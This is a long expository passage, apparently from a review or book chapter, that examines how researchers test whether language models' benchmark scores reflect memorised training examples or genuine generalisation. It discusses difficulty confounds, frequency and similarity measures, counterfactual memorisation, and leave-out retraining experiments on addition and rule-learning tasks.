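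A regression does the same job and can handle more factors at once. Let $d_i$ be 1 if item $i$ has a duplicate and $h_i$ be 1 if it is hard, with both 0 otherwise, and fit

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ correct}) = \alpha + \beta d_i + \gamma h_i.$$

The fit gives $\beta = 0.30$ without the difficulty term $\gamma h_i$, but adding the term gives $\alpha = 0.9$, $\gamma = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. Researchers often model the logarithm of the odds instead, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Adding the difficulty term then reduces $\beta$ from 1.39 to 0. The model can also use a continuous difficulty rating and include terms for length or subject.

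Now suppose that the model does memorise, but that this helps only on hard items. It solves 60% of the hard items with duplicates and still 40% of those without. The raw gap grows from 30 points to 34, a change that is easy to miss. Stratifying by difficulty shows a difference of 0 points on easy items and 20 on hard ones. The regression above would give the average, 10 points, unless the researcher adds a term for the product $d_i h_i$. But memorising the duplicates accounts for only 20 of the 670 correct answers, far too few for the memorisation hypothesis to hold on this benchmark.

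Adjusting for difficulty has limits. With 1,000 items, the adjusted gap in the original example has a standard error of about 3 points, so a researcher could easily miss a real effect of 5 points. Errors in the difficulty labels are a bigger problem. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, each difficulty group contains both easy and hard items. Items with duplicates then outscore the others by 22 points in both groups, so most of the spurious gap remains after the adjustment.

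### Measuring difficulty without the model

The difficulty measure must not come from the model under test. If memorisation raised the model's accuracy on items with duplicates, a measure based on that accuracy would rate those items as easy, and adjusting for difficulty would remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

A different model may not help either, because training collections resemble one another. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to each of the trivia questions in TriviaQA across five large text collections. Questions with more relevant documents in one collection tended to have more in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

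Human performance is a better source of difficulty ratings. CodeForces rates its problems by how well contestants of known strength did on them. For factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues used a set that five people had each answered, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for models. This is evidence that these questions are not harder to understand. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the check measures how hard a question is to read and look up, not how hard its answer is to recall or guess.

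Riddell and colleagues searched both the Stack, on which StarCoderBase was trained, and the Pile, an older public collection of about 800 gigabytes. For 104 of the 500 MBPP exercises, the Stack contained a program that their tools scored as a perfect match for the solution. Only two of those 104 also had a perfect match in the Pile. They could therefore use a model trained on the Pile to show how hard the 104 exercises are without a matching program in the training data.

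StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP exercises it had seen in training and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 exercises and about 22% of the rest, calculated from its 19.6% on the whole benchmark. The exercises StarCoderBase had seen were, if anything, harder than the others for a model that had not seen them. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in StarCoderBase's results, although StarCoderBase was much better at programming, and exercises that are hard for a weak model need not be hard for a strong one.

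The method fails on HumanEval because 16 of the 20 exercises with a perfect match in the Pile also had one in the Stack, so models trained on one corpus can't serve as a control for models trained on the other. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 60% of those 20 exercises and 8.3% of the rest, but we can't tell from the data whether the gap comes from memorisation or from the 20 being easier.

A perfect match did not always mean a copy. The semantic tool compares the structure of programs and ignores many details, so it matched a function that returns the last digit of a number with one that shifts a number's binary digits. Such false matches are especially likely for short programs. StarCoderBase also failed on some exercises with ten or more matching solutions in its training data. One asked for "the closest smaller number than n", for which the expected answer is $n - 1$. Seeing many functions that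 return $n - 1$ during training helps a model little if it doesn't connect them with this description.

Later work on code models has a related ambiguity. In *Learned or Memorized*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks by making small changes to the prompts and measuring how far performance fell. They acknowledge that a large fall could come from memorisation or from a gap in the model's knowledge that made the changed item too hard.

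### Frequent numbers and well-known names

Even with a perfect control for difficulty, familiar and unfamiliar items can still differ in how much practice the model has had with them. Two influential studies from 2022 examined the amount of practice by counting how often the terms in a question occurred in the training data. Their models are now several generations old and much weaker than current ones.

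Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic questions to three models trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs there and defined the performance gap as

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%).$$

The largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9% of multiplications right when its prompt included two solved examples. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, where overall accuracy was 88.2%, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile.

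Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do equally well on rare and frequent numbers. That is true if the model has fully mastered the procedure, but a model could follow a general method and still be unreliable on some of the single-digit products it requires. More exposure to particular numbers would then improve accuracy even if the model had stored no copy of the question. Numbers that are frequent in text also tend to be small or round, which makes them easy to multiply by any method, and the test questions multiplied a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. Comparing 24 with 23 partly avoids this problem because they are almost the same size, and accuracy on 24 was more than 20 points higher.

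The gap also depends on the model's overall accuracy. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and a gap of zero. The model may well have learned the rule, which is only to add a 0 to the number, but accuracy that high leaves hardly any room for a gap, whatever the model is doing. Accuracy near zero also leaves hardly any room, so gaps from tasks with very different average accuracy are not comparable. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain.

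Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, rose from 25% on TriviaQA questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

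They also checked whether general familiarity with a name was enough. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy over the full set of questions, but it didn't predict accuracy among questions for which fewer than five documents mention both names. This suggests that the model needs text that connects the two names, and that a famous subject doesn't help by itself.

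Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal link by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on C4, a large collection of web text, and once on C4 without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many relevant documents, and little on those that had had few, where it was already low. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training by the same proportion, so the second model was slightly worse in general. Because the researchers report the drop only for questions whose documents they had deleted, it is hard to say how much of it reflects the shorter training.

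Still, the main result is very likely right, because no procedure leads from "Dante" to "Florence", so a model must have stored the fact in some form to answer reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as programming or arithmetic, where a model could use a method instead of a stored answer. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset of commonsense questions about obscure people and things, cites several later studies that also found models weaker on rarely mentioned facts, and one that found code models weaker on tasks with infrequent labels. It was built because earlier work had studied recall of such facts but not reasoning about them.

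### Tracking the frequencies of phrases

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by comparing four types of task. They used the Pythia models, a family trained on the Pile, with up to 12 billion parameters. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, such as an English phrase and its French translation. They then counted how often each pair occurs in the same training document. For a question phrase $s^x$ and an answer phrase $s^y$, the counts $C$ give an estimate of how strongly the training text links the two:

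$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}.$$

If 200 documents contain $s^x$ and 50 of them also contain $s^y$, the estimate is 0.25.

In all four tasks, the larger models generally did better on items whose phrase pairs were more common. Wang and colleagues point out that this pattern fits either memorisation or generalisation, since more relevant text could also help a model to generalise. They therefore tested whether the probability the model gives to the correct answer phrase rises and falls with the estimate above. They call the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorisation".

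The correlation was above 0.35 for TriviaQA and grew with model size. It was above 0.25 for MMLU questions that mainly require knowledge, but shrank as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K's school mathematics questions. In translation, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory for factual questions and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning.

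The contrast between tasks is plausible and agrees with the results on facts, but the measure does not test the memorisation hypothesis as defined here. A model can answer from a single stored near-duplicate, which barely changes any phrase count, so the correlation would be low even though the answer came from memory. The correlation could also be high without memorisation, because people write about true facts more often than false ones, and a model that had learned which facts are true would therefore give high probability to pairs that often occur together. The mathematics result is weaker still, since the Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K questions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) still uses a version of the measure, based on the longest matching run of words in the training data.

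Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt's instructions so that their phrases became more or less common in the training data. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the more common wording and 23.2% with the less common one. On GSM8K, the less common wording did slightly better (2.8% against 2.7%). The questions stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the TriviaQA difference. However, one wording may have been clearer than the other, and a single pair of prompts per task is not enough to rule that out.

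### When similarity predicts nothing

If similarity to the training data drove performance in general, it should predict which benchmarks a model does well on. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, starting with an experiment that kept the task the same and changed the language. They asked Pythia-6.9B whether each of 1,000 posts came from an internet forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science, then repeated the test with the posts translated into other languages. The model did best in English, the language closest to its training data. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy fell gradually as the translated share grew.

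When a model trained mostly on English is less accurate on the same task with posts in another language, that is a real similarity effect. It isn't evidence of memorisation, because the model will also understand less of those posts.

Yauney and colleagues then compared the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied language benchmark. They correlated six measures of each task's similarity to the training data with the scores of three models, two of which were tested both with and without examples in the prompt. None of the 30 correlations was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Within tasks, the questions that Pythia-6.9B answered correctly were no closer to their nearest training document than those it got wrong. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, another model's accuracy was unrelated to an item's similarity to either the pretraining data or the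 task's own training examples.

The comparison between tasks was not very sensitive. With fewer than 20 tasks and such a strict threshold, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.7 to count as significant. The strongest correlation was in the expected direction but fell just short, at 0.67. Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis, and suggest that all the tasks may have been too similar to the training data for the remaining differences to matter.

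Another of their experiments shows that difficulty can change greatly while similarity stays the same. They gave the model the same forum posts and asked whether each was posted before or after noon. The texts were as similar to the training data as before, but accuracy was no better than guessing.

### The choice of similarity measure

The similarity measures that Yauney and colleagues used also ranked tasks differently. One compares how often pairs of words occur in the task and in the training data. Another, MAUVE, compares the distributions of embeddings from the two. A third takes each question's cosine similarity to its closest training document. No two of these measures agreed significantly on which BIG-bench Lite tasks were most similar to the training data. For C4, the rank correlation between MAUVE and closest-document similarity was −0.48, so tasks that were more similar to C4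 by one measure tended to be less similar by the other.

A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one that works can therefore support almost any conclusion. Researchers should choose the measure before looking at the scores, based on the explanation they are testing. Instance-based generalisation predicts an effect of the few closest examples, so testing it requires nearest-neighbour similarity or, better, labels that identify which neighbours are real duplicates. Testing an explanation based on practice requires a measure of the amount of related text. A regression that includes both measures can test whether a duplicate helps more than the amount of related text would predict.

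Spiesberger and colleagues recently fine-tuned Olmo 3 on texts whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark items but which were not duplicates of them. Scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, so high embedding similarity alone was not enough to improve them much.

### Planted paraphrases and natural variation

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, suspected that similarity does predict performance if one measures it well. They estimated the density of the training data around each test item,

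$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x, x_i),$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the test item, the $x_i$ are the embeddings of the $n$ training texts, and $K_h$ is a kernel whose bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a text's weight falls with distance. Unlike nearest-neighbour similarity, density increases with the number of close texts as well as with their closeness.

In their first experiment, they varied the density themselves. They chose 1,000 of the 14,042 MMLU test questions at random and had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes on about 100,000 other questions, mixed with up to three paraphrases of each chosen question and sometimes an exact copy. Because the choice was random, the chosen questions were no easier on average than the rest.

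Kirchenbauer and colleagues' regression for this experiment is a useful template for other studies. It predicts whether an answer is correct from density, with a separate baseline for each question length, each subject and each question within a subject. Since every question appears under several training conditions, these baselines account for most of the differences in difficulty between questions. Accuracy rose with both paraphrases and exact copies of a question in the training data, and an exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. Density also predicted accuracy ($p < 0.001$), although computing it requires neither the correct answers nor the model's output. Even so, they judged the effect of leaked questions too small to invalidate benchmark scores for models of this size.

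Their second experiment used the density already in the pretraining data. They divided the Pile, with repeated documents removed, into about 3.5 billion overlapping passages of 50 words, and measured how well Pythia-6.9B predicted various texts. Because longer texts are easier to predict per word, they compared only texts of similar length in their plots and included length in their regressions.

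When Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated density from the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each passage from the Pile, the model predicted better in denser regions. When they used a random sample of the Pile instead, it predicted slightly worse in denser regions. They suggest that a text fairly close to a random collection of others may not be especially close to any particular text. The full formula weights the two estimates by the number of passages each represents, so the neighbours, 1,000 out of 3.5 billion passages, have almost no effect on the result.

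For MMLU, local density had no significant relationship with how well the model predicted the questions ($p = 0.95$), and only a slight one with how well it predicted the correct answers. On a sample of instructions from another collection, OpenOrca, local density was related to how well the model predicted the questions but not the answers. The memorisation hypothesis is about accuracy, which none of these pretraining results measure.

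Besides their size, the two experiments differ in how they handle confounders. Planting paraphrases at random breaks the link between an item's difficulty and its duplicates, whereas relying on natural density leaves every confounder in place. Random planting also lets researchers compare results for the same item with and without duplicates in training. In their own fine-tuning experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues tested the same questions on a model trained with duplicates and on one trained without them, and analysed the difference for each question. Each question is equally hard in both conditions, so researchers don't need to measure its difficulty.

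## Removing training examples and retraining small models

A researcher trains one model on all the data and another on the same data without the examples the first may have memorised, then checks whether the second model still gets the test item right. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because, like planting duplicates at random, it allows a comparison of results on the same test item.

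The answer can still change for other reasons. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Removing examples also leaves less data to learn from. Researchers therefore repeat the runs and compare the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

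### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score for each training example. Let $S$ be a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ the model that results from training on it, and $M(A(S), x)$ that model's performance on example $x$. Then

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)].$$

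The first term averages over subsets that include $x$, and the second over subsets that don't. If models trained with a document predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 35%, the document's counterfactual memorisation is 0.25.

Retraining without one example at a time would estimate the score directly, but it takes far too much computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that even rough scores for 50,000 pictures would require millions of training runs. They instead trained a fixed number of models on random subsets of the pictures. For each example, they split these same models into those that had trained on it and those that hadn't, and compared the two groups' average results on that example.

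Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 language models per dataset, each with about 112 million parameters, on random quarters of roughly 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Its memorisation score is the difference in prediction accuracy between those two groups. Unusual text scored highest, such as an old press notice in capital letters (0.65), while an ordinary news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Easy passages scored low because any model could predict them, and the hardest passages did too because even models trained on them didn't learn them. The models went through their data 60 times, far more often than large language models usually do. Scores rose with every pass, so their levels don't carry over to larger models.

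The memorisation hypothesis is about test items, so the more relevant quantity is the effect of a training example $x$ on a different item $x'$. The formula stays the same except that $M$ now measures performance on $x'$. Training on one news article raised accuracy by 0.38 on a copy of it in the validation set. For two slightly different reports of the same ice hockey game, the effect was 0.07. No single training document had much effect on accuracy for a typical validation document. This could mean that the models had learned general patterns, or that they relied on several similar documents at once.

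### Near-duplicates hide memorisation

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time if its training data included at least one copy of it, and 30% of the time otherwise. The question has $k$ near-copies in the full data, and each random subset contains a fraction $r$ of the documents. A model trained without the original has also missed all the near-copies with probability $(1-r)^k$, so

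$$\text{mem}(x) = (0.95 - 0.30)\,(1-r)^k.$$

With $r = 0.25$, the score is 0.65 with no near-copies, 0.49 with one and 0.21 with four. With 49 near-copies it is less than one in a million, because a model trained without the original will still have seen about 12 of them. The score detects the model's dependence on stored copies only when copies are rare, even though that dependence is equally strong in every case.

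The same pattern appears in real data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that about 38,000 of some two million news articles had a near-duplicate, and that among these articles the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Stock-option notices that a website generated from a template scored only about 0.036. Giving duplicated text low scores suited the researchers, who wanted to set aside common phrases and widely known facts, but it is a serious flaw in a test of the memorisation hypothesis.

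The remedy is to keep or drop whole clusters of near-duplicates together. For a cluster $C$ and a test item $x'$, the estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[M(A(S), x') \mid C \subset S] - \mathbb{E}\,[M(A(S), x') \mid C \cap S = \varnothing].$$

In the example above, this gives 0.65 however many copies there are. But the result depends on how the clusters are drawn. If a researcher finds them by matching strings, reworded copies stay in the training data and the score is still too low. If the clusters include every semantic duplicate, removing one may also remove the examples a model needs to learn the method. Researchers should therefore widen the clusters in stages and report accuracy at each stage. A sharp fall after removing only close copies is good evidence that the model relies on stored examples, but a fall that comes only after removing most material on the topic is much harder to interpret.

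### Rare examples and the long tail

Memorising a training example can improve accuracy on new items. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on some data a learner has to memorise to get close to the best possible accuracy. His model treats a dataset as a mixture of many types of item, such as different kinds of bus within the class "bus". A learner can't do well on a type without seeing an example of it, and many types are so rare that only one example is in the training set. The learner can't tell these useful examples from mislabelled pictures or outliers. Memorising all of them lets it do well on rare types it would otherwise fail on, and memorising the useless ones does little harm because few test items resemble them.

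Rare types can together make up a large share of the data. Suppose there are 20,000 types, each making up one in 100,000 items, so that together they make up 20% of the data. In a training set of 50,000 items, about 6,000 of these types will appear exactly once, and they will account for about 6% of test items. A learner that does not memorise these single examples will get most of those test items wrong.

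Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. They looked for pairs in which training on a memorised picture raised the chance of a correct answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 774 of those 888, only one training picture had an effect that large.

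They then removed the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which is strong evidence that networks can classify a new item by relying on one or a few memorised examples. But accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.06% to 73.52%. Over 18,000 training pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, and the great majority of them had no strong effect on any test picture of their class. On ImageNet, removing the most memorised 32% of training pictures lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%.

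On this evidence, individually memorised pictures account for a small part of these networks' accuracy. This is a lower limit, because the search for pairs misses test pictures that depend on a group of similar training pictures. Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data, since the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session.

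*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, using an approximation that avoids retraining. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argued that a model can also combine memorised rare examples to handle new items. If so, a correct answer may depend on memorised examples that don't closely resemble the question.

### Leaving out a square of sums

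Removing training examples at random rarely removes every neighbour of a test item. Hu and colleagues instead removed a whole neighbourhood. Their main dataset contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and their main model was GPT-2, a pretrained language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to write the answer directly after the question.

GPT-2 trained on a random 70% of the sums got all the others right. A random split can't show whether the model learned a rule or relied on similar training examples, because almost every test sum has a close neighbour in the training set. A sum such as 50 + 50 has eight immediate neighbours (49 + 50, 51 + 49 and so on), and the chance that all eight fall in the test set is about 1 in 15,000.

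Hu and colleagues then left out every sum in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This removed a square of 21 × 21 = 441 sums and left 9,559 for training, far more than in the random split. Every number still appeared in training. GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. Instance-based generalisation predicts this pattern, because sums near the edge are a step or two away from a training example, whereas 50 + 50 is 11 steps away.

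The hole persisted when the researchers moved the square, rebalanced the data so that all digits were equally frequent, or extended the table to numbers below 500 and enlarged the square with it. It also appeared in other tasks, including addition in base nine and a word problem about counting chickens and rabbits. But when they shrank the side of the square from 20 to 10, the hole disappeared and GPT-2 again scored 100%.

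### Why 47 + 48 fails and 42 + 43 doesn't

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the addition column by column before giving the answer, a format called a scratchpad. The model now solved many sums in the middle of the square, but it failed almost completely on two triangular groups of them. One group includes 47 + 48, which takes two steps:

- Units: 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
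- Tens: 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

The step 4 + 4 + 1 occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and their units add up to ten or more. All such sums were in the missing square. The model couldn't learn the step from the units column either, since nothing carries into it. For 42 + 43, the model needs only 4 + 4 = 8, which it could learn from the units of sums such as 14 + 24. The other triangle includes 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1.

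Hu and colleagues concluded that the model was mechanically reciting steps it had seen. That seems right, but reciting steps is different from relying on neighbouring sums. A learner that does column addition from a table of digit sums, with the entry for 4 + 4 + 1 missing, would fail on the same sums in the forties. Such a learner is following a rule by Hu and colleagues' own definition, but it lacks a basic fact that the rule uses because the experiment removed every example of it.

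The same problem affects the experiment without a scratchpad. The square contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5, so training included no examples of these combinations in the tens column. The smaller square covers only 45 to 55 and leaves sums such as 41 + 42 and 58 + 59 in the data. The hole may therefore have disappeared because the training data again included neighbouring sums or because it again included these digit combinations.

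Two of the errors that Hu and colleagues report are better explained by digit combinations missing from the training data than by reliance on similar examples. They trained Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from random parameters on base-nine sums, again with a square left out. The model answered 400 + 400 with 500 and 400 + 401 with 501, although the correct answers in base nine are 800 and 801. Hu and colleagues took these errors as a sign that the model relies on closely related cases, but copying the answer of a nearby training sum would have come much closer to the correct answers. Only the first digit is wrong in each error, and the missing square contained all sums in which both numbers start with 4.

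Two other results support the explanation that the models relied on neighbouring training examples. Without a scratchpad, GPT-2 solved sums near the edge of the square even though their tens digits were just as unfamiliar as those in the middle. Holes also appeared in a small transformer that added numbers modulo 59 and treated each number as a single symbol, so there were no digit columns. Earlier researchers had found a general method for this task in networks of the same design.

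A cleaner experiment would remove the training examples closest to the test sums but keep examples of every step needed to solve them. For three-digit addition, a researcher could leave out every sum in which both numbers are between 440 and 460. Other sums would still contain every digit combination in every column, with and without a carry. A model that adds column by column should then solve the omitted sums, while one that relies on similar examples should fail on sums near the middle of that range.

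### The hole depends on the model

Even a clean result would apply to the retrained model, not the original. The 9,559 remaining sums fit the rule $a + b$, but they also fit many other functions that differ from it only inside the square. If the retrained model gets the sums in the square wrong, it has learned one of those other functions. The model trained on a random split could still have learned addition, because its data ruled out far more of the alternatives.

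The function a network learns depends partly on its design. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two pretrained models of about a billion parameters, on modular addition and on a simple linear function. After fine-tuning on the same data, both models scored close to 100% on the training examples. OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer, had a clear hole, but FANformer-1B, whose attention mechanism includes sine and cosine functions, had no obvious hole in either task. The missing examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the models also differed in how much text they had seen in pretraining, so their designs may not fully account for the different results.

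Pretraining also affects the result. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on base-nine addition, they found no clear hole. They note that this doesn't prove the model had learned the rule, because its accuracy fell to 51% on six-digit sums. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back. What the model gained from pretraining therefore seems to have been tied to ordinary digits. A learned procedure could also be tied to them, so this doesn't settle whether the model relied on memorised examples.

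The largest experiment by Hu and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with their conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main chat model of 2023, on base-nine sums of numbers below 700. They left out a square of number pairs with a side of 300, or 18.5% of all the sums. The model still got 97.5% of the sums in the square right, compared with 99.98% on test sums in a random split. Hu and colleagues count the remaining errors, which cluster in one area, as evidence of case-based reasoning. But if removing the neighbours lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points, the model was not *mainly* relying on them.

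GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included base-nine sums, in which case the square was never empty of training examples. Hu and colleagues had no way to check. The experiments that removed all relevant data used models trained from scratch, which were either small or trained only on sums. To test a capable model on a region with no training examples, researchers would have to remove the relevant examples from web-scale training data.

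### Training on explicit rules

Hu and colleagues also tried to teach the rule directly, with a method called rule-following fine-tuning. The prompt includes a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote each line as it applies it and to write down every value that changes.

Putting a program in the prompt and training the model to quote the relevant rule at each step greatly improved length generalisation, meaning accuracy on longer problems than those in training. After training on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got about 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% for the scratchpad method. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to reach over 95% on 12-digit sums. The remaining errors were mostly slips, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Quoting the rule at each step mattered most. Leaving the program out of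 the prompt made little difference as long as the model still quoted it in its answer.

Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, extended the method to 88 tasks. They first trained models to follow rules on 76 of them, then fine-tuned the models on new tasks with problems of length 1 to 5 and tested them on lengths up to 30. These models did significantly better than models trained only on the new task.

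These results show that a pretrained transformer can carry out a written procedure on problems much longer than those it trained on. The missing square tests a harder task, which is finding the procedure from solved examples. Writing out every step also makes long problems more familiar. A 12-digit sum may be new, but each step adds two digits and a carry, which the training examples covered, so a model could in principle handle each step by recalling a stored case.

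### Seen sub-steps in multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had already made a similar case in *Faith and Fate* without removing any training examples. They represented solutions to multiplication problems, and to a problem about choosing numbers from a list, as graphs that link each intermediate result to the results it depends on. They then checked how often the calculation behind each intermediate result occurred in the training data. These calculations were significantly more frequent in training for problems that the model got right. From this they concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of calculations they have seen.

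Hu and colleagues note that this evidence is indirect because it is only a correlation. But it fits the scratchpad results, where the model failed on sums that needed an unseen step.

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it wrote out its steps. A model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional mistakes would also do worse on larger problems. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Dziri and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and found that wrong values usually came from a mistake in an earlier step, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

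Another of their findings is harder to explain as the models following a written procedure. The fine-tuning data included no multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number. When the models got these right, 82.3% of the solutions still contained at least one mistake in the steps, so the final answers in those solutions cannot have come from the steps alone. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many products in pretraining, but couldn't look inside the models to check. There are 810,000 products of this size, and the models could also have worked out the answers internally by some other method.

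### Which examples does an answer depend on?

The leave-square-out method assumes that a model relies on examples that look similar to the test item. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which this need not be true. Each input is a sequence of three symbols. One lookup table turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate value, and another turns that value and the third symbol into the answer.

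Suppose that in the training data, AB and CD give the same answer when followed by E. A learner might infer that AB and CD are interchangeable. If it has also seen the answer to ABF, it can then answer CDF, although the two inputs share only the symbol F. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of the training data as the set of inputs that a learner can reach through such substitutions.

They filled the tables at random, so there was no simpler rule to find, and trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. The more contexts in which two pairs of symbols had given the same result, the more accurate the model was on inputs that required swapping them. A single shared context was enough in principle but often not in practice. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. Nothing in the training data determined those answers, so this result doesn't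 show a failure to learn rules. The experiment does show that an answer can depend on many scattered examples, most of which a similarity search would miss. Removing the nearest neighbours could therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the model still relied on what it had seen of particular symbols.

Researchers can also remove too many training examples. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025), models trained on visual puzzles that omitted certain rules. One model scored 92.62% on puzzles with familiar rules and 47.00% on puzzles with an omitted rule. The study attributes the gap to memorised patterns, but a model that had properly learned the familiar rules might also be unable to work out a new one from a single puzzle. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a graded measure of how well training covers each component of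 a task, from even coverage to complete absence. Researchers can use it to look for the level of coverage at which accuracy starts to fall.

### Recovering a rule that similarity gets wrong

If a transformer still gets an item right after its nearest training examples are removed, it could have used more distant ones. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task that rules this out. In a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the model's direct training signal.

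If the missing pattern is 111, the correct output is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Changing one cell always reverses the output, so every nearest neighbour of a missing pattern has the wrong output. Gray proves that this makes the standard methods of predicting from similarity, including nearest-neighbour voting and common kernel methods, fail on the missing pattern.

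The training data still contained indirect information about the missing pattern's output. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict several time steps in a row, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. If a model got the missing output wrong, its later predictions for other cells were also wrong, and training corrected those. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing output. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs recovered it. In a related task, models that predicted only one step ahead never recovered the missing outputs.

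Gray found a similar result with chains of two logical or arithmetic operations, where one pair of operations never occurred together in training. On four such pairs he examined closely, the models' accuracy was between 28% and 73%, while the similarity-based methods reached at most 18%. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) also reports that transformers could join facts they had seen separately into longer chains than any in their training data.

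Gray's experiment disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. It is weaker evidence about large language models, as he acknowledges, because the networks were tiny and many runs failed. The training data also contained enough information to work out the missing output, and it is unclear how often that is true of ordinary text.

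## Removing similar images from web-scale training data

Gray's networks were tiny, and most of the other retraining experiments used small models or narrow datasets. The most complete removal test on a large pretrained model comes from computer vision. A research group in Tübingen searched a web-scale training set for images that resembled the test images, removed them, and retrained CLIP, a model of images and text that OpenAI introduced in 2021, on the remaining data.

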